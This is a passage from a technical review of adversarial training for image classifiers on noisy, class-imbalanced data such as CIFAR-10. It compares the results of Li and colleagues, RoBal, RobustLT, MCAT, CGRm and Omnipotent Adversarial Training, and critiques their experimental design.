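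A simple model of two classes shows how this could happen. Normal images have one strong feature that survives an attack and many weak ones that do not. Hard images lack the strong feature. In the training set they instead have an equally strong detail that the network can memorise, but in new images that detail is weak enough for an attacker to overturn. Adversarial training drops the weak features and divides its weight between the strong feature and the memorised detail, in proportion to the numbers of normal and hard images, $m$ and $n$. Lee and colleagues proved that raising $n$ lowers robust accuracy on both kinds of image. Raising $n$ also lowers clean accuracy on normal images and increases it on hard ones. The model assumes that memorised details are fragile in new images, so it explains the pattern without proving that real photographs behave this way.

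Removing hard images raises robustness but wastes information, and the best number to remove changes with the attack budget. Lee and colleagues instead soften the labels in proportion to difficulty. They count how often the network misclassifies each image in the first 90 epochs and rescale the counts to a score $s$ between 0 and 1. From then on, the recorded label gets a target probability of

$$1 - (1-\lambda)\,s$$

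and the other classes share the rest. With $\lambda = 0.6$, for example, the target is 100% for the easiest image, 80% for one halfway up the scale and 60% for the hardest. The network then has less reason to memorise a hard label, but still learns something from it.

Lee and colleagues compared this with two alternatives: removing the hardest 10% of images, and spreading the same total amount of softening equally across all labels. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255 under adaptive AutoAttack, a faster variant of AutoAttack.

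| Dataset | Standard adversarial training | Hardest 10% removed | Equal softening | Softening by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2% / 51.8% | 86.4% / 52.6% | 87.0% / 52.0% | 87.1% / 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9% / 27.4% | 62.3% / 28.1% | 63.0% / 27.7% | 63.0% / 29.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.0% / 35.2% | 92.7% / 40.9% | 92.7% / 38.4% | 92.9% / 42.0% |

Softening by difficulty gave the best robustness on all three datasets, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Equal softening achieved little on the two CIFAR datasets, so the benefit there depends on which labels the method softens. On the house-number dataset, the gain over standard training was 24 points under PGD but only 7 under the stronger test. Softened labels probably hinder PGD more than they improve the network's actual robustness.

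These are averages on the standard versions of the datasets. On long-tailed data, the difficulty score would have the same problem as the small-loss rule, because networks misclassify tail images for much of training whether or not their labels are right. The method would then soften correct tail labels the most. Ranking difficulty within each class, as RoLT does with distance, might prevent this, but in a class where most labels are wrong, the few correctly labelled images could still rank as the hardest.

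## How much robustness is lost when both faults are present?

On CIFAR-10, 40% label noise lowered the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training by 3.0 points when the classes were equal in size, and by 6.4 points when the largest class was ten times the size of the smallest. These figures come from a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, the main one to vary both faults and measure accuracy under attack. Most of the other training methods they tested show the same pattern under symmetric noise, but not under asymmetric noise. The way they built the datasets also makes it hard to tell how much of the extra loss comes from the imbalance.

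Other work on attacks has tended to study the two faults separately. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (2023) tests its method on noisy labels and on imbalanced classes in separate experiments, and *rSDNet* adds label noise only to balanced datasets.

### Four training sets compared

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at imbalance ratios of 10, 20 and 50 and noise rates from 20% to 80%. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255 on the balanced test set. These are the results of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second:

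| | Correct labels | 40% symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes | 82.9% / 47.8% | 74.8% / 44.9% |
| Imbalance ratio 10 | 72.3% / 35.3% | 49.0% / 28.9% |

Imbalance alone cost 12.5 points of robust accuracy and noise alone cost 3.0. If the two losses simply added up, the network trained with both faults would have lost 15.5 points. It lost 19.0. The difference is the interaction:

$$(35.31 - 28.87) - (47.83 - 44.88) = 6.44 - 2.95 = 3.49 \text{ points}$$

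Instead of adding to the loss from imbalance, noise might remove the same fraction of whatever robustness a network has. On balanced data, it removed 6%. Removing the same fraction at an imbalance ratio of 10 would have left 33.1%, which is 4.3 points above the measured figure. The combined loss is therefore larger than it would be if the losses were either additive or proportional. The interaction is even stronger for clean accuracy, which noise lowered by 8.1 points on balanced data and by 23.3 points at a ratio of 10.

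The fall in clean accuracy accounts for the whole fall in robust accuracy caused by noise. At an imbalance ratio of 10, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack was 49% with correct labels and 59% with 40% noise. The network trained on noisy labels classified far fewer images correctly, and those were probably the easy ones, whose predictions are harder for an attack to change.

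That holds only for a network saved at the right moment. The figures above come from the point in training at which each network was most robust. By the end of training, the picture was different:

| Training set | Robust accuracy, best point | Robust accuracy, end | Correct answers that survived the attack, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, correct labels | 47.8% | 41.9% | 50% |
| Balanced, 40% noise | 44.9% | 32.4% | 44% |
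| Ratio 10, correct labels | 35.3% | 29.7% | 40% |
| Ratio 10, 40% noise | 28.9% | 13.3% | 29% |

Between the best point and the end of training, the network trained with both faults lost 15.6 points of robust accuracy to robust overfitting, more than half of what it had, but only 2.4 points of clean accuracy. Each network trained on correct labels lost about 6 points of robust accuracy. Memorising wrong labels would have this effect, because networks fit them late in training and they damage robustness more than clean accuracy. The interaction between the two faults was 7.0 points at the end of training, twice as large as at the best point.

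### Does the pattern hold for other methods?

Li and colleagues tested standard adversarial training and four other forms of it: TRADES, SAT, TE and RoBal. SAT and TE use the network's earlier predictions to soften or replace labels. RoBal, from Wu and colleagues, corrects the class scores for the number of images under each label. The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy each method lost to symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, measured at its best point in training.

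| Method | 40% noise, balanced | 40% noise, ratio 10 | 60% noise, balanced | 60% noise, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.0 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| TRADES | 6.2 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| SAT | 2.1 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 18.3 |
| TE | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 18.8 |
| RoBal | 3.0 | 1.5 | 10.8 | 13.3 |

At 60% noise, every method lost more robustness at an imbalance ratio of 10 than on balanced data. At 40% noise, the same was true of every method except RoBal, which lost only half as much at a ratio of 10 as on balanced data. Noise still lowered RoBal's clean accuracy more at a ratio of 10, by 20.8 points compared with 11.1 on balanced data, much as it did for the other methods.

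RoBal probably kept its robustness partly because it corrects for class frequencies. Every label in these datasets has the same purity, so the number of images under each label is the right quantity to correct for.

The training schedule may be another reason for RoBal's resistance to noise. RoBal trained for 80 epochs, while the other methods trained for 200 and so had more time to memorise wrong labels. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, also found that RoBal's official code cuts the learning rate in every epoch after the 60th, so the network almost stops learning. When they used the schedule in the RoBal paper instead, robust overfitting appeared. Li and colleagues took most settings from official code. If those included the code's schedule, part of RoBal's resistance came from stopping early.

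Under standard training, raising the imbalance ratio from 10 to 20 made little further difference to the drop caused by label noise. The drop grew from 6.4 to 7.2 points at 40% noise and shrank from 3.0 to 2.9 points at 20% noise.

Some of the losses at 60% noise would probably be larger if there were more accuracy left to lose. A network that gives every image the same label scores 10% on CIFAR-10, with or without an attack. At an imbalance ratio of 10 and 60% noise, SAT reached 18.7% clean and 16.7% robust accuracy, so the attack lowered its accuracy by only 2 percentage points. A network that almost always assigns one or two common labels would produce similar figures. The calculation for two classes under attack predicted this kind of collapse when noise and imbalance are both severe, but Li and colleagues do not report which labels their networks assigned.

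The CIFAR-100 results show how much the choice of scale matters. For standard training, robust accuracy changed as follows:

| Imbalance ratio | Correct labels | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 12.9% | 9.0% | 8.0% |

At an imbalance ratio of 10, 60% noise reduced robustness by 5.5 points, compared with 6.9 on balanced data, but the proportional loss was larger (37% against 28%). At 40% noise, all five methods, including RoBal, lost more at a ratio of 10 than on balanced data, both in points and proportionally. The evidence for an interaction between noise and imbalance is therefore good at 40% symmetric noise, but at higher rates on CIFAR-100 it depends on which measure is used.

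### Asymmetric noise gives a different answer

When wrong labels go to a similar class (asymmetric noise), the interaction mostly disappears or reverses. At 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, standard training lost 2.2 points of robust accuracy on balanced data and 4.0 at an imbalance ratio of 10. RoBal showed a similar difference, but TRADES, SAT and TE all lost fewer points at a ratio of 10 than on balanced data. At 60% noise, all five methods lost fewer points at a ratio of 10. Standard training, for example, lost 6.1 points there and 12.8 on balanced data.

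Clean accuracy at 60% noise was higher with uneven classes (56.0%) than with balanced ones (51.8%), although the uneven training set was less than half the size. The likely cause is that Li and colleagues added the noise before they deleted images by observed label, since uneven classes can't plausibly be an advantage in themselves.

In the full dataset, 60% of birds carry the label airplane, and the same share of cats, deer and trucks carry the labels dog, horse and automobile. A network that learns the most common label for each kind of image will therefore get all four classes wrong. The deletion then removes most of the images labelled dog and horse, because those classes come late in the long tail. The mislabelled cats and deer go with them. If the procedure keeps every image of a label that has fewer than its target number, the shares work out as follows:

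| True class | Correct label, balanced data | Correct label, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 40% | 52% |
| Cat | 40% | 79% |
| Deer | 40% | 85% |
| Truck | 40% | 26% |

Making the classes uneven corrected the labels of cats and deer, shifted the balance toward correct labels for birds, and made labels less accurate only for trucks. The overall noise rate fell slightly, from 24% to about 22%. We can therefore learn little about how asymmetric noise and imbalance act together by comparing the two training sets.

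### The runs that failed

Several results are missing because training did not converge. Standard training, TRADES, SAT and TE all failed at an imbalance ratio of 50, on both datasets and at every noise rate, including zero. On CIFAR-10, they also failed at a ratio of 20 with 60% symmetric noise, and all five methods failed at 80% noise even on balanced data.

The failures at a ratio of 50 with correct labels are surprising, because Wu and colleagues ran standard adversarial training at ratios of 50 and even 100 in 2021 without such failures. Yue and colleagues obtained 54.91% clean and 26.75% robust accuracy with standard training of a ResNet-18 on long-tailed CIFAR-10. Adversarial training can work on data this uneven, so the failures probably reflect the training settings that Li and colleagues used.

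The failure at an imbalance ratio of 20 with 60% noise is better evidence of an interaction. The same settings worked at that ratio with correct labels, and at that noise rate with balanced classes, but not when the two faults were combined. Leaving such a run out of the averages understates the combined harm.

### How uneven were the noisy datasets?

The order of noise and deletion also affects the experiments with symmetric noise, because the stated imbalance ratio is calculated from the noisy labels, and the true classes are much more even. At a stated ratio of 50 with 40% noise, the smallest true class has about 678 images instead of 100, and the true ratio is about 5.

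The table lists these true ratios, calculated from the usual class sizes, alongside the robust accuracy of Li and colleagues' method, Omnipotent Adversarial Training. This method uses a second network to correct the labels.

| Noise rate | True ratio when the labels have a ratio of 10 | Robust accuracy of their method | True ratio when the labels have a ratio of 50 | Robust accuracy of their method |
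|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 41.7% | 50 | 31.3% |
| 20% | 5.2 | 42.7% | 10.8 | 36.1% |
| 40% | 3.1 | 42.9% | 5.0 | 37.5% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 42.8% | 2.7 | 35.6% |

At a stated imbalance ratio of 50, adding 40% label noise raised robust accuracy by 6 points. Wrong labels on a fixed set of images should not raise accuracy, but here the noise also changed which images were in the training set. Once the method has corrected most of the labels, it has nearly seven times as many truck images to learn from as without noise. On balanced data, where noise cannot change the class sizes, the method's robust accuracy stayed between 48.1% and 48.6% at every noise rate.

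The other methods can't recover those extra trucks so easily, because they treat a truck labelled airplane as one more wrong label. At a ratio of 10 and 40% noise, about 25% of the trucks carry the label truck and 19% the label airplane. The correct label is still the most common, but so narrowly that an attack that makes trucks and airplanes harder to tell apart could easily reverse the order. At 60% noise, 22% of trucks carry the label airplane and only 13% the label truck, so a network that minimises its average loss should call a truck an airplane even without an attack. The same is true of ships. So even with unlimited data, standard training would still lose some of the 14.3 points it lost at 60% noise.

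The comparison also doesn't control for the amount of data. A ratio of 10 leaves about 20,400 of the 50,000 training images. With 40% noise, that means about 12,300 correct labels instead of 30,000. Noise might do more damage to any small training set, even a balanced one, and Li and colleagues did not train on a balanced noisy set of the reduced size. *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training* uses balanced sets of matching size and concludes that imbalance harms robustness more than the shortage of images does, but its comparison has no added label noise.

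Li and colleagues also chose each network's best checkpoint by its robustness to a 20-step PGD attack on the test images, then reported AutoAttack results on the same images. This inflates the results for every method, probably most for networks trained with both faults, because their robustness falls fastest after its peak and someone without a clean test set could easily miss that peak. The interaction is therefore likely to be larger in practice than the reported 3.5 points. Without checkpoint selection, it is 7.0 points at the end of training.

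The tables give one figure per setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so differences as small as the 1.5 points that separate RoBal's two losses at 40% noise could be chance. The tables also give no accuracy for individual classes, so they can't show whether the extra loss falls on trucks and ships, as expected from the argument about small classes, or on all classes alike. A smaller problem is that the caption above the main results for balanced CIFAR-10 labels the noise asymmetric, while the table's heading and the text label it symmetric and results for asymmetric noise appear elsewhere in the paper.

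Li and colleagues ran one test with natural label errors, using 100,000 images from Clothing1M. Standard training reached 55.2% clean accuracy and 36.9% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The dataset has both faults, and no version of it lacks either one, so these figures can't separate their effects.

### What happens to clean accuracy

Experiments without attacks more often build the long tail first and add noise afterwards, which keeps the true ratio fixed. Wei and colleagues report both noisy and correct labels at three ratios. For ordinary training on CIFAR-10, their clean accuracies are:

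| Imbalance ratio | Correct labels | 20% noise | 50% noise | Points lost to 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.8% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 23.5 |
| 50 | 77.4% | 63.6% | 43.4% | 34.0 |
| 100 | 71.8% | 62.2% | 38.7% | 33.1 |

Label noise of 50% removed 27% of the network's accuracy at an imbalance ratio of 10, and 46% at a ratio of 100. On CIFAR-100, the loss fell from 29.4 to 24.7 points as the ratio rose, but grew from 52% to 63% as a share of accuracy. Measuring the loss in points and as a proportion also gives conflicting results for the robust accuracies of Li and colleagues. The effect of 20% noise was less regular. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 13.8 points at a ratio of 50 but only 9.7 at a ratio of 100.

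Correcting for class size did not remove the interaction here. LDAM-DRW gives small classes wider margins and, late in training, more weight. With 50% noise, it lost 19.4 points at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 35.6 at a ratio of 100. Wei and colleagues' method, RoLT, lost less at both ratios, but its loss also grew, from 10.9 points to 22.4. This is probably because extra weight on a small class also falls on its many wrong labels.

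In their experiments on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% label noise, ordinary training averaged 14.2% accuracy, but accuracy varied widely with class size. It was 32.1% in classes with more than 100 images, 7.9% in classes with 20 to 100, and almost zero in classes with fewer than 20.

Lu and colleagues kept the imbalance ratio at 10 and varied only the noise, so their tables show how more noise affects each method's accuracy but not how much of the harm depends on imbalance. Raising symmetric noise from 40% to 60% on CIFAR-10 lowered the accuracy of logit adjustment from 70.6% to 54.9%. Their own method, TABASCO, lost less than a point on CIFAR-10 but 10.5 points on CIFAR-100, so a method that withstands added noise on ten classes can still lose substantial accuracy on a hundred.

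Karthik, Revaud and Chidlovskii (2021) made the reverse comparison in *Learning from Long-Tailed Data with Noisy Labels*, with natural label noise throughout and a changing imbalance ratio. They trained on Clothing1M as collected and on two long-tailed versions of it. ELR, like DivideMix, is a method for noisy labels. The last column shows results for a network that first learned features without labels.

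| Imbalance ratio | DivideMix | ELR | Features learned without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 74.2% | 71.1% |
| 50 | 67.1% | 63.9% | 69.3% |
| 100 | 64.9% | 59.6% | 68.2% |

ELR and DivideMix were the best methods on the data with an imbalance ratio of 1 and the worst on the most imbalanced data. Karthik and colleagues attribute this to the methods' assumptions. ELR treats what a network learns early as correct, which fails for small classes because the network learns them late. DivideMix pushes the network's predictions towards equal class shares, which is wrong for a long-tailed training set. The results have two weak points. The paper's table and data description list ratios of 50 and 100 for the two long-tailed versions, but one passage gives 5 and 10. Clothing1M also lacks a full set of correct labels, so it is unknown how much of ELR's 14.6-point loss would have occurred without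 noise.

Recent methods still perform poorly when both faults are present. In *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026), Akhtar and colleagues tested training losses on class-imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with 20% and 40% wrong labels. Averaged over the six combinations of dataset and noise rate, their loss had a class-balanced error of 70.0%, compared with 72.3% for the best competitor. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026) reports similarly poor results on CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50% label noise, where a method for class imbalance reached 21.8% accuracy and one for noisy labels reached 28.6%.

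### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would run adversarial training on four sets of equal size, such as 20,400 images each. Two sets would be balanced and two would have a true imbalance ratio of 10, and one set in each pair would have 40% label noise. The experimenter would create the imbalance before adding the noise, as Lu and colleagues do, and as Li and colleagues do in their 2026 work on CARE. At that ratio, if the noise is spread evenly, only about 25% of the images labeled as the smallest class would belong to it. In the 2023 experiments the figure was 60%, so standard adversarial training has not yet been tested where the arithmetic of small classes suggests the danger is greatest.

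Experiments should also vary the direction of the noise. If wrong labels go to classes in proportion to their size, about 56% of the images labeled as the smallest class belong to it. If the noise only moves images from small classes to large ones, as in *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning*, that share does not fall, but the small classes lose images and the observed imbalance ratio rises. Comparing these versions would separate two explanations. If noise reduced robustness more on imbalanced data whatever its direction, the imbalance itself would be the likely cause. If the extra loss appeared only where the small classes' labels became less accurate, the cause would be images from large classes mislabeled as small ones, and cleaning the small classes' few labels would remove most of that loss.

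Each setting would need several training runs, with the class sizes reshuffled so that truck is not always the smallest class. The experimenter would choose the stopping point using separate images and report clean and robust accuracy for every class at that point and at the end of training. Running each set with and without a correction for class frequency, on the same schedule, would show whether RoBal's small loss at 40% noise came from its method or from its shorter training.

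## Which training methods restore robustness on noisy, imbalanced data?

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared six training methods on data with both wrong labels and uneven classes. Their own method, Omnipotent Adversarial Training, kept the most robustness in every such test, at least when they used each network's best checkpoint. This method corrects the labels, then adjusts for class size. Most other methods for long-tailed data assume that the labels are right, and wrong labels disrupt each of them in a different way.

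### Correcting the scores for class size

Logit adjustment, also known as balanced softmax, is the most common correction. It changes the cross-entropy loss to

$$L = -\log \frac{n_y^{\tau}\, e^{z_y}}{\sum_j n_j^{\tau}\, e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_j$ is the network's score for class $j$, $n_j$ is the number of training images with that label, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. Multiplying by $n_j^\tau$ is the same as adding $\tau \log n_j$ to the score.

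Suppose a dataset has 5,000 airplanes and 50 trucks, and $\tau$ is 1. If the network gives a picture of a truck equal scores for both classes, the loss assigns truck a probability of 1%. The network has to score truck 4.6 higher than airplane to make the two probabilities equal. At test time, the formula omits the class counts.

Wu and colleagues combined standard adversarial training with many corrections of this kind, one at a time. These are some of their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50:

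| Change to standard adversarial training | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% |
| Sampling small classes more often | 58.62% | 25.06% | 24.25% |
| Weighting the loss by class size | 64.33% | 34.53% | 29.01% |
| Rescaling the class weights after training | 73.84% | 39.05% | 28.23% |
| Logit adjustment | 74.46% | 32.45% | 30.55% |
| RoBal | 74.51% | 33.87% | 32.04% |

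Logit adjustment raised clean accuracy by 12.1 points but robust accuracy by only 2.4. Most of the images it helped the network classify were still easy to attack. Oversampling small classes lowered both accuracies, probably because the network repeatedly saw the same few images from those classes.

The average hides a larger shift in robust accuracy from head classes to tail classes. Zhao and colleagues report that, for a ResNet at the same imbalance ratio under PGD, logit adjustment raised robust accuracy on the eight tail classes from 13.2% to 22.8%. Their overall figures imply that robust accuracy on the two head classes fell from about 79% to 69%.

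### Gains that disappear under a stronger attack

Rescaling the class weights seems to add almost 10 points of robustness under PGD but adds none under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues traced the false gain to how PGD weights each wrong class by its current probability. If a method multiplies all scores by a large number, the probabilities of the wrong classes fall to almost zero on images that the network gets right, so the gradient vanishes and PGD stalls.

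Dividing all scores by a large number also weakens the attack. Every class then has nearly the same probability, so the attack pushes all images of a class in the same direction, regardless of their differences. Scaling doesn't change which score is highest, so the network's predictions stay the same in both cases. Many corrections for class imbalance change the scale of the scores, so a gain under PGD alone is weak evidence that they improve robustness.

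### From RoBal to AT-BSL and TAET

RoBal combines logit adjustment with a last layer that scales the class weight vectors and the image features to a fixed length, so that only the angle between them counts. A head class then gains nothing from having a longer weight vector. Successful attacks tended to lengthen the feature vectors in Wu and colleagues' tests, but lengthening them can't change RoBal's prediction.

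RoBal also requires the correct class to win by a margin of

$$m_y = \frac{\tau_m}{s}\log\frac{n_y}{n_{\min}} + m_0$$

where $s$ scales the scores, $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest class, and $\tau_m$ and $m_0$ are settings. The margin is larger for large classes because logit adjustment on its own lets a head class win with a lower score than a tail class. A last term, borrowed from TRADES, penalises differences between the network's answers on the original and the attacked image.

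Logit adjustment alone produced 2.4 of the 3.9 points RoBal gained under AutoAttack. RoBal's lead over TRADES grew from 1.6 points at an imbalance ratio of 10 to 3.0 points at a ratio of 100.

In AT-BSL (2024), Yue and colleagues dropped most of RoBal's additions. They kept standard adversarial training with logit adjustment and added strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as shifts in colour and shape). TAET (2025), by Wang Yu-Hang and colleagues, first trains with ordinary cross-entropy to stabilise the network, then switches to a loss that evens out performance between classes.

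Zhang and colleagues retrained these methods with one wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50. Under AutoAttack, standard adversarial training reached 26.2%, TAET 27.9%, RoBal 28.9% and AT-BSL 34.6%. Augmentation probably accounts for much of AT-BSL's lead. When Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18, AT-BSL reached 38.4% under PGD. Zhao and colleagues measured 32.0% for logit adjustment with a ResNet, but the two teams may have differed in other settings too.

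Results from different papers are hard to combine. At the same imbalance ratio, RoBal scored 28.9% in this comparison and 32.0% in its original paper. Li and colleagues also measured 32.0%, with a smaller network. Many of the improvements reported for newer methods are smaller than this three-point difference.

### Larger training attacks for smaller classes

RobustLT (2026), the method of Zhang and colleagues, leaves the loss alone and changes the attack used in training. It gives rare classes a larger perturbation budget than common ones:

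$$\epsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon + \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{j} p_j\sqrt{\log K_j}}\,\epsilon$$

Here $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $y$, $p_j$ is the share of training images in class $j$, and $\alpha$ controls how unequal the budgets are. The average budget over all training images stays at $\epsilon$.

With $\alpha = 0.3$ (the team's setting for CIFAR-10), an imbalance ratio of 50 and a base budget of 8/255, the formula gives budgets of about 5.6/255 for airplanes, 8.0/255 for automobiles and 12.9/255 for trucks. The network must therefore classify a larger region around each truck image as "truck", which pushes the decision boundary back towards the head classes. RobustLT also starts all budgets at zero and raises them over the first 80% of training on CIFAR-10. The gradual increase is meant to reduce the drift term in the team's bound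 on robust risk by keeping the adversarial examples from changing too abruptly between steps.

The formula comes from a two-class Gaussian model like that of Hu and colleagues. In that model, a linear classifier with weights $w$ treats both classes equally if

$$(A-\epsilon_{\text{major}})^2 - (A-\epsilon_{\text{minor}})^2 = \frac{2\sigma^2\log K}{\|w\|_1^2}$$

where $A$ is the average distance of the class means from zero, weighted by $w$, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The paper states that suitable budgets always exist, but this isn't so. In Hu and colleagues' worked example, the robust classifier gives equal weight to four features, so $A = 1$, $\|w\|_1 = 2$ and $\log K = 2$. The difference of squares must then be 1, which is impossible if the majority class has any positive budget below 1. Spreading the weight over many features makes the condition easier to meet, so the theory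 is a reason to try the idea, not a guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues added RobustLT to several existing methods. They report overall accuracy under AutoAttack at a ratio of 50, and tail accuracy under 20-step PGD at a ratio of 100, again on CIFAR-10:

| Base method | All classes, AutoAttack, ratio 50 | With RobustLT | Tail classes, PGD, ratio 100 | With RobustLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.2% | 27.5% | 10.9% | 13.7% |
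| TAET | 27.9% | 29.6% | 20.3% | 24.5% |
| RoBal | 28.9% | 31.0% | 18.5% | 26.9% |
| AT-BSL | 34.6% | 37.5% | 26.4% | 32.3% |

The gains are consistent, and robust accuracy on the head classes falls only slightly. With AT-BSL at a ratio of 100, it fell from about 69% to 67% on the two head classes. At a ratio of 50, AT-BSL gained 4.1 points under PGD and 2.9 under AutoAttack, so most of the improvement remains under the stronger attack. The tail gains in the table may also be smaller under AutoAttack.

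### Reshaping the feature space and the boundaries

MCAT (2026), by Xian and colleagues, tries to spread the classes evenly in the network's feature space by pushing the class weight vectors towards equal lengths and equal angles between them. It also tries to keep the training attacks realistic. For each class, a small generator network learns to produce typical features, and the method penalizes attacks that move an image's features far from anything the generator can produce.

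The paper reports tail results under AutoAttack, which are rare in this field. These are for CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 100:

| Method | Robust accuracy, all classes equal | Robust accuracy, tail classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| RoBal | 20.6% | 13.2% |
| TAET | 22.6% | 15.6% |
| AT-BSL | 22.8% | 15.5% |
| MCAT | 27.4% | 20.0% |

Two sets of results in the paper give reason to distrust MCAT's lead. The paper's figures for MCAT at this setting range from 20.0% to 25.6% in the tail and from 31.5% to 37.5% overall. In the ablation, which tests the parts separately, the attack penalty alone raised clean accuracy by 0.2 points and the even spacing alone by 0.4, but the full method raised it by 6.2.

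MCAT's theory is also faulty. Its first theorem states that no small attack can change any prediction if the angles between weight vectors are wide enough. This is false because an image whose features lie halfway between two weight vectors is on the decision boundary, however wide the angle, so even a tiny attack can change its class. The proof of the second theorem adds the attack penalty to the loss, whereas the method subtracts it.

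The generators may also do less than intended. Their training objective compares a feature vector made from random input with the features of an unrelated image from the same class. The average squared difference is smallest when a generator ignores the random input and always returns the class average. With fully trained generators, the penalty would therefore only hold attacked images near the average of their class.

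CGRm (2026), by Zhao and colleagues, acts on the particular confusions that attacks cause. At intervals during training, it attacks a subset of the training images and records how often class $i$ ends up as class $j$. It then gives each pair of classes a weight of

$$\hat G_{ij} = P_{ij}\,\sqrt{\frac{n_j}{n_{\max}}}\;A_{ij}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of attacked images from class $i$ that the network assigns to class $j$, $n_j / n_{\max}$ is the size of class $j$ relative to the largest class, and $A_{ij}$ is large if the two classes have similar features. For the pairs with the highest weights, a penalty requires the true class to beat the wrong one by a margin.

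If attacked trucks are misclassified as automobiles and frogs equally often, and truck features are equally similar to those of both classes, CGRm still gives the truck–automobile pair about three times the weight of the truck–frog pair at an imbalance ratio of 50, because automobile is a much larger class. CGRm also raises the loss weight of classes that do badly under attack, and it includes both logit adjustment and RobustLT's budgets.

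On CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 50, CGRm added to standard adversarial training reached 35.3% accuracy under PGD, and 27.9% on the tail classes. CGRm includes two corrections that already work, so comparing it only with standard adversarial training would overstate its benefit. In the same tests, logit adjustment alone reached 32.0% and 22.8%, and RoBal reached 33.5% and 26.7%. On CIFAR-100, CGRm beat RoBal by only 0.2 points overall, and on Tiny ImageNet it matched logit adjustment.

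### What wrong labels do to these corrections

All of these methods either take class sizes from the labels or measure something else for each class. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RobustLT assumes known class frequencies, which may be unavailable in practice. Relying on the labels can go wrong, as in the earlier long-tailed CIFAR-10 example, where the true imbalance ratio is 100, symmetric noise reaches 40%, and only 30 of the 579 images labelled truck are trucks.

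Logit adjustment handles noisy, imbalanced data best, but the class counts it uses should match the labels the network trains on. With the true counts, the truck score has to overcome a handicap of 4.6 relative to airplane, while with the observed counts the handicap is only 1.75. The observed counts are correct while the network trains on the noisy labels, but not after a method has corrected those labels. Even counts that match the training labels don't fully restore robustness under attack.

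RobustLT gives its larger budgets to the wrong images. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the truck budget should be about 13.8/255, but the observed counts reduce it to 9.9/255. About 95% of the images that receive this budget are not trucks, and the 20 trucks with other labels mostly get less. A larger budget makes wrong labels harder to fit, but also the 30 correct truck labels, which have few other correctly labelled trucks nearby to support them.

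CGRm would treat correct predictions as errors. Of the 579 images labelled "truck", 222 show airplanes, and a perfect classifier would classify them as airplanes. Measured against the labels, its accuracy on trucks would be 5%, and 38% of the images labelled "truck" would be assigned to airplane, the largest class. CGRm would then push these images away from that class. TAET could fail in a similar way, because the classes with the most wrong labels look like the ones that most need help.

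MCAT's class averages have the same weakness in small classes as Wei and colleagues' prototypes. The penalty would keep the features of attacked images of real trucks close to those of other classes.

Methods designed for label noise fail when the classes are also imbalanced. SAT and TE, two of the methods that Li and colleagues tested, rely on the network's earlier predictions. On long-tailed data, those predictions favour the head classes, so a wrong "automobile" prediction can override a correct "truck" label.

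### Omnipotent Adversarial Training, step by step

Li and colleagues address both label noise and class imbalance by training two networks. One, which they call the oracle, only has to work out the correct labels of the training images, not withstand attacks. The other, the robust classifier, learns from the oracle's labels. The oracle trains first in each epoch.

1. **Resampling.** Before training starts, the method repeats randomly chosen images until every observed label has as many images as the largest one. Only the oracle uses this enlarged set.
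2. **Label correction.** If the oracle gives any class a probability of at least 0.8, that class becomes the image's label. Otherwise the image keeps its old label.
3. **Nearest-neighbour splitting.** For each image, the method finds the 200 images with the most similar features and takes their most common label. If this matches the image's corrected label, the image goes into a "clean" set, and otherwise into a "noisy" one.
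4. **Contrastive learning.** The oracle learns to give two differently altered copies of a picture similar features. This needs no labels, so it uses every image. Ordinary training with labels uses only the clean set.
5. **Counting the classes.** The oracle labels the whole original training set, and the method counts the images in each predicted class.
6. **Robust training.** The robust classifier trains on attacked images, with logit adjustment based on the new counts. Its targets are soft labels, meaning the oracle's full list of probabilities.

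For example, a truck image may be mislabelled as an airplane, while the oracle gives it probabilities of 85% for truck and 10% for automobile. The attack then pushes the image away from the truck class, and the robust classifier learns to return roughly the oracle's probabilities. Standard adversarial training would use the airplane label for both the attack and the training target.

Two further terms connect the networks. One favours oracle predictions that differ from the robust classifier's, so that the classifier has something new to learn. The other brings the classifier's features for an attacked image closer to the oracle's features for the original.

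Keeping the resampled images away from the robust classifier is sensible, since oversampling small classes lowered robustness in Wu and colleagues' tests. But resampling could still disturb the nearest-neighbour vote. Li and colleagues describe splitting the resampled set, which at an observed ratio of 50 contains about 50 copies of each image under the rarest label. Those copies would be the image's closest neighbours, making up a quarter of the 200 votes and always supporting the label it already has.

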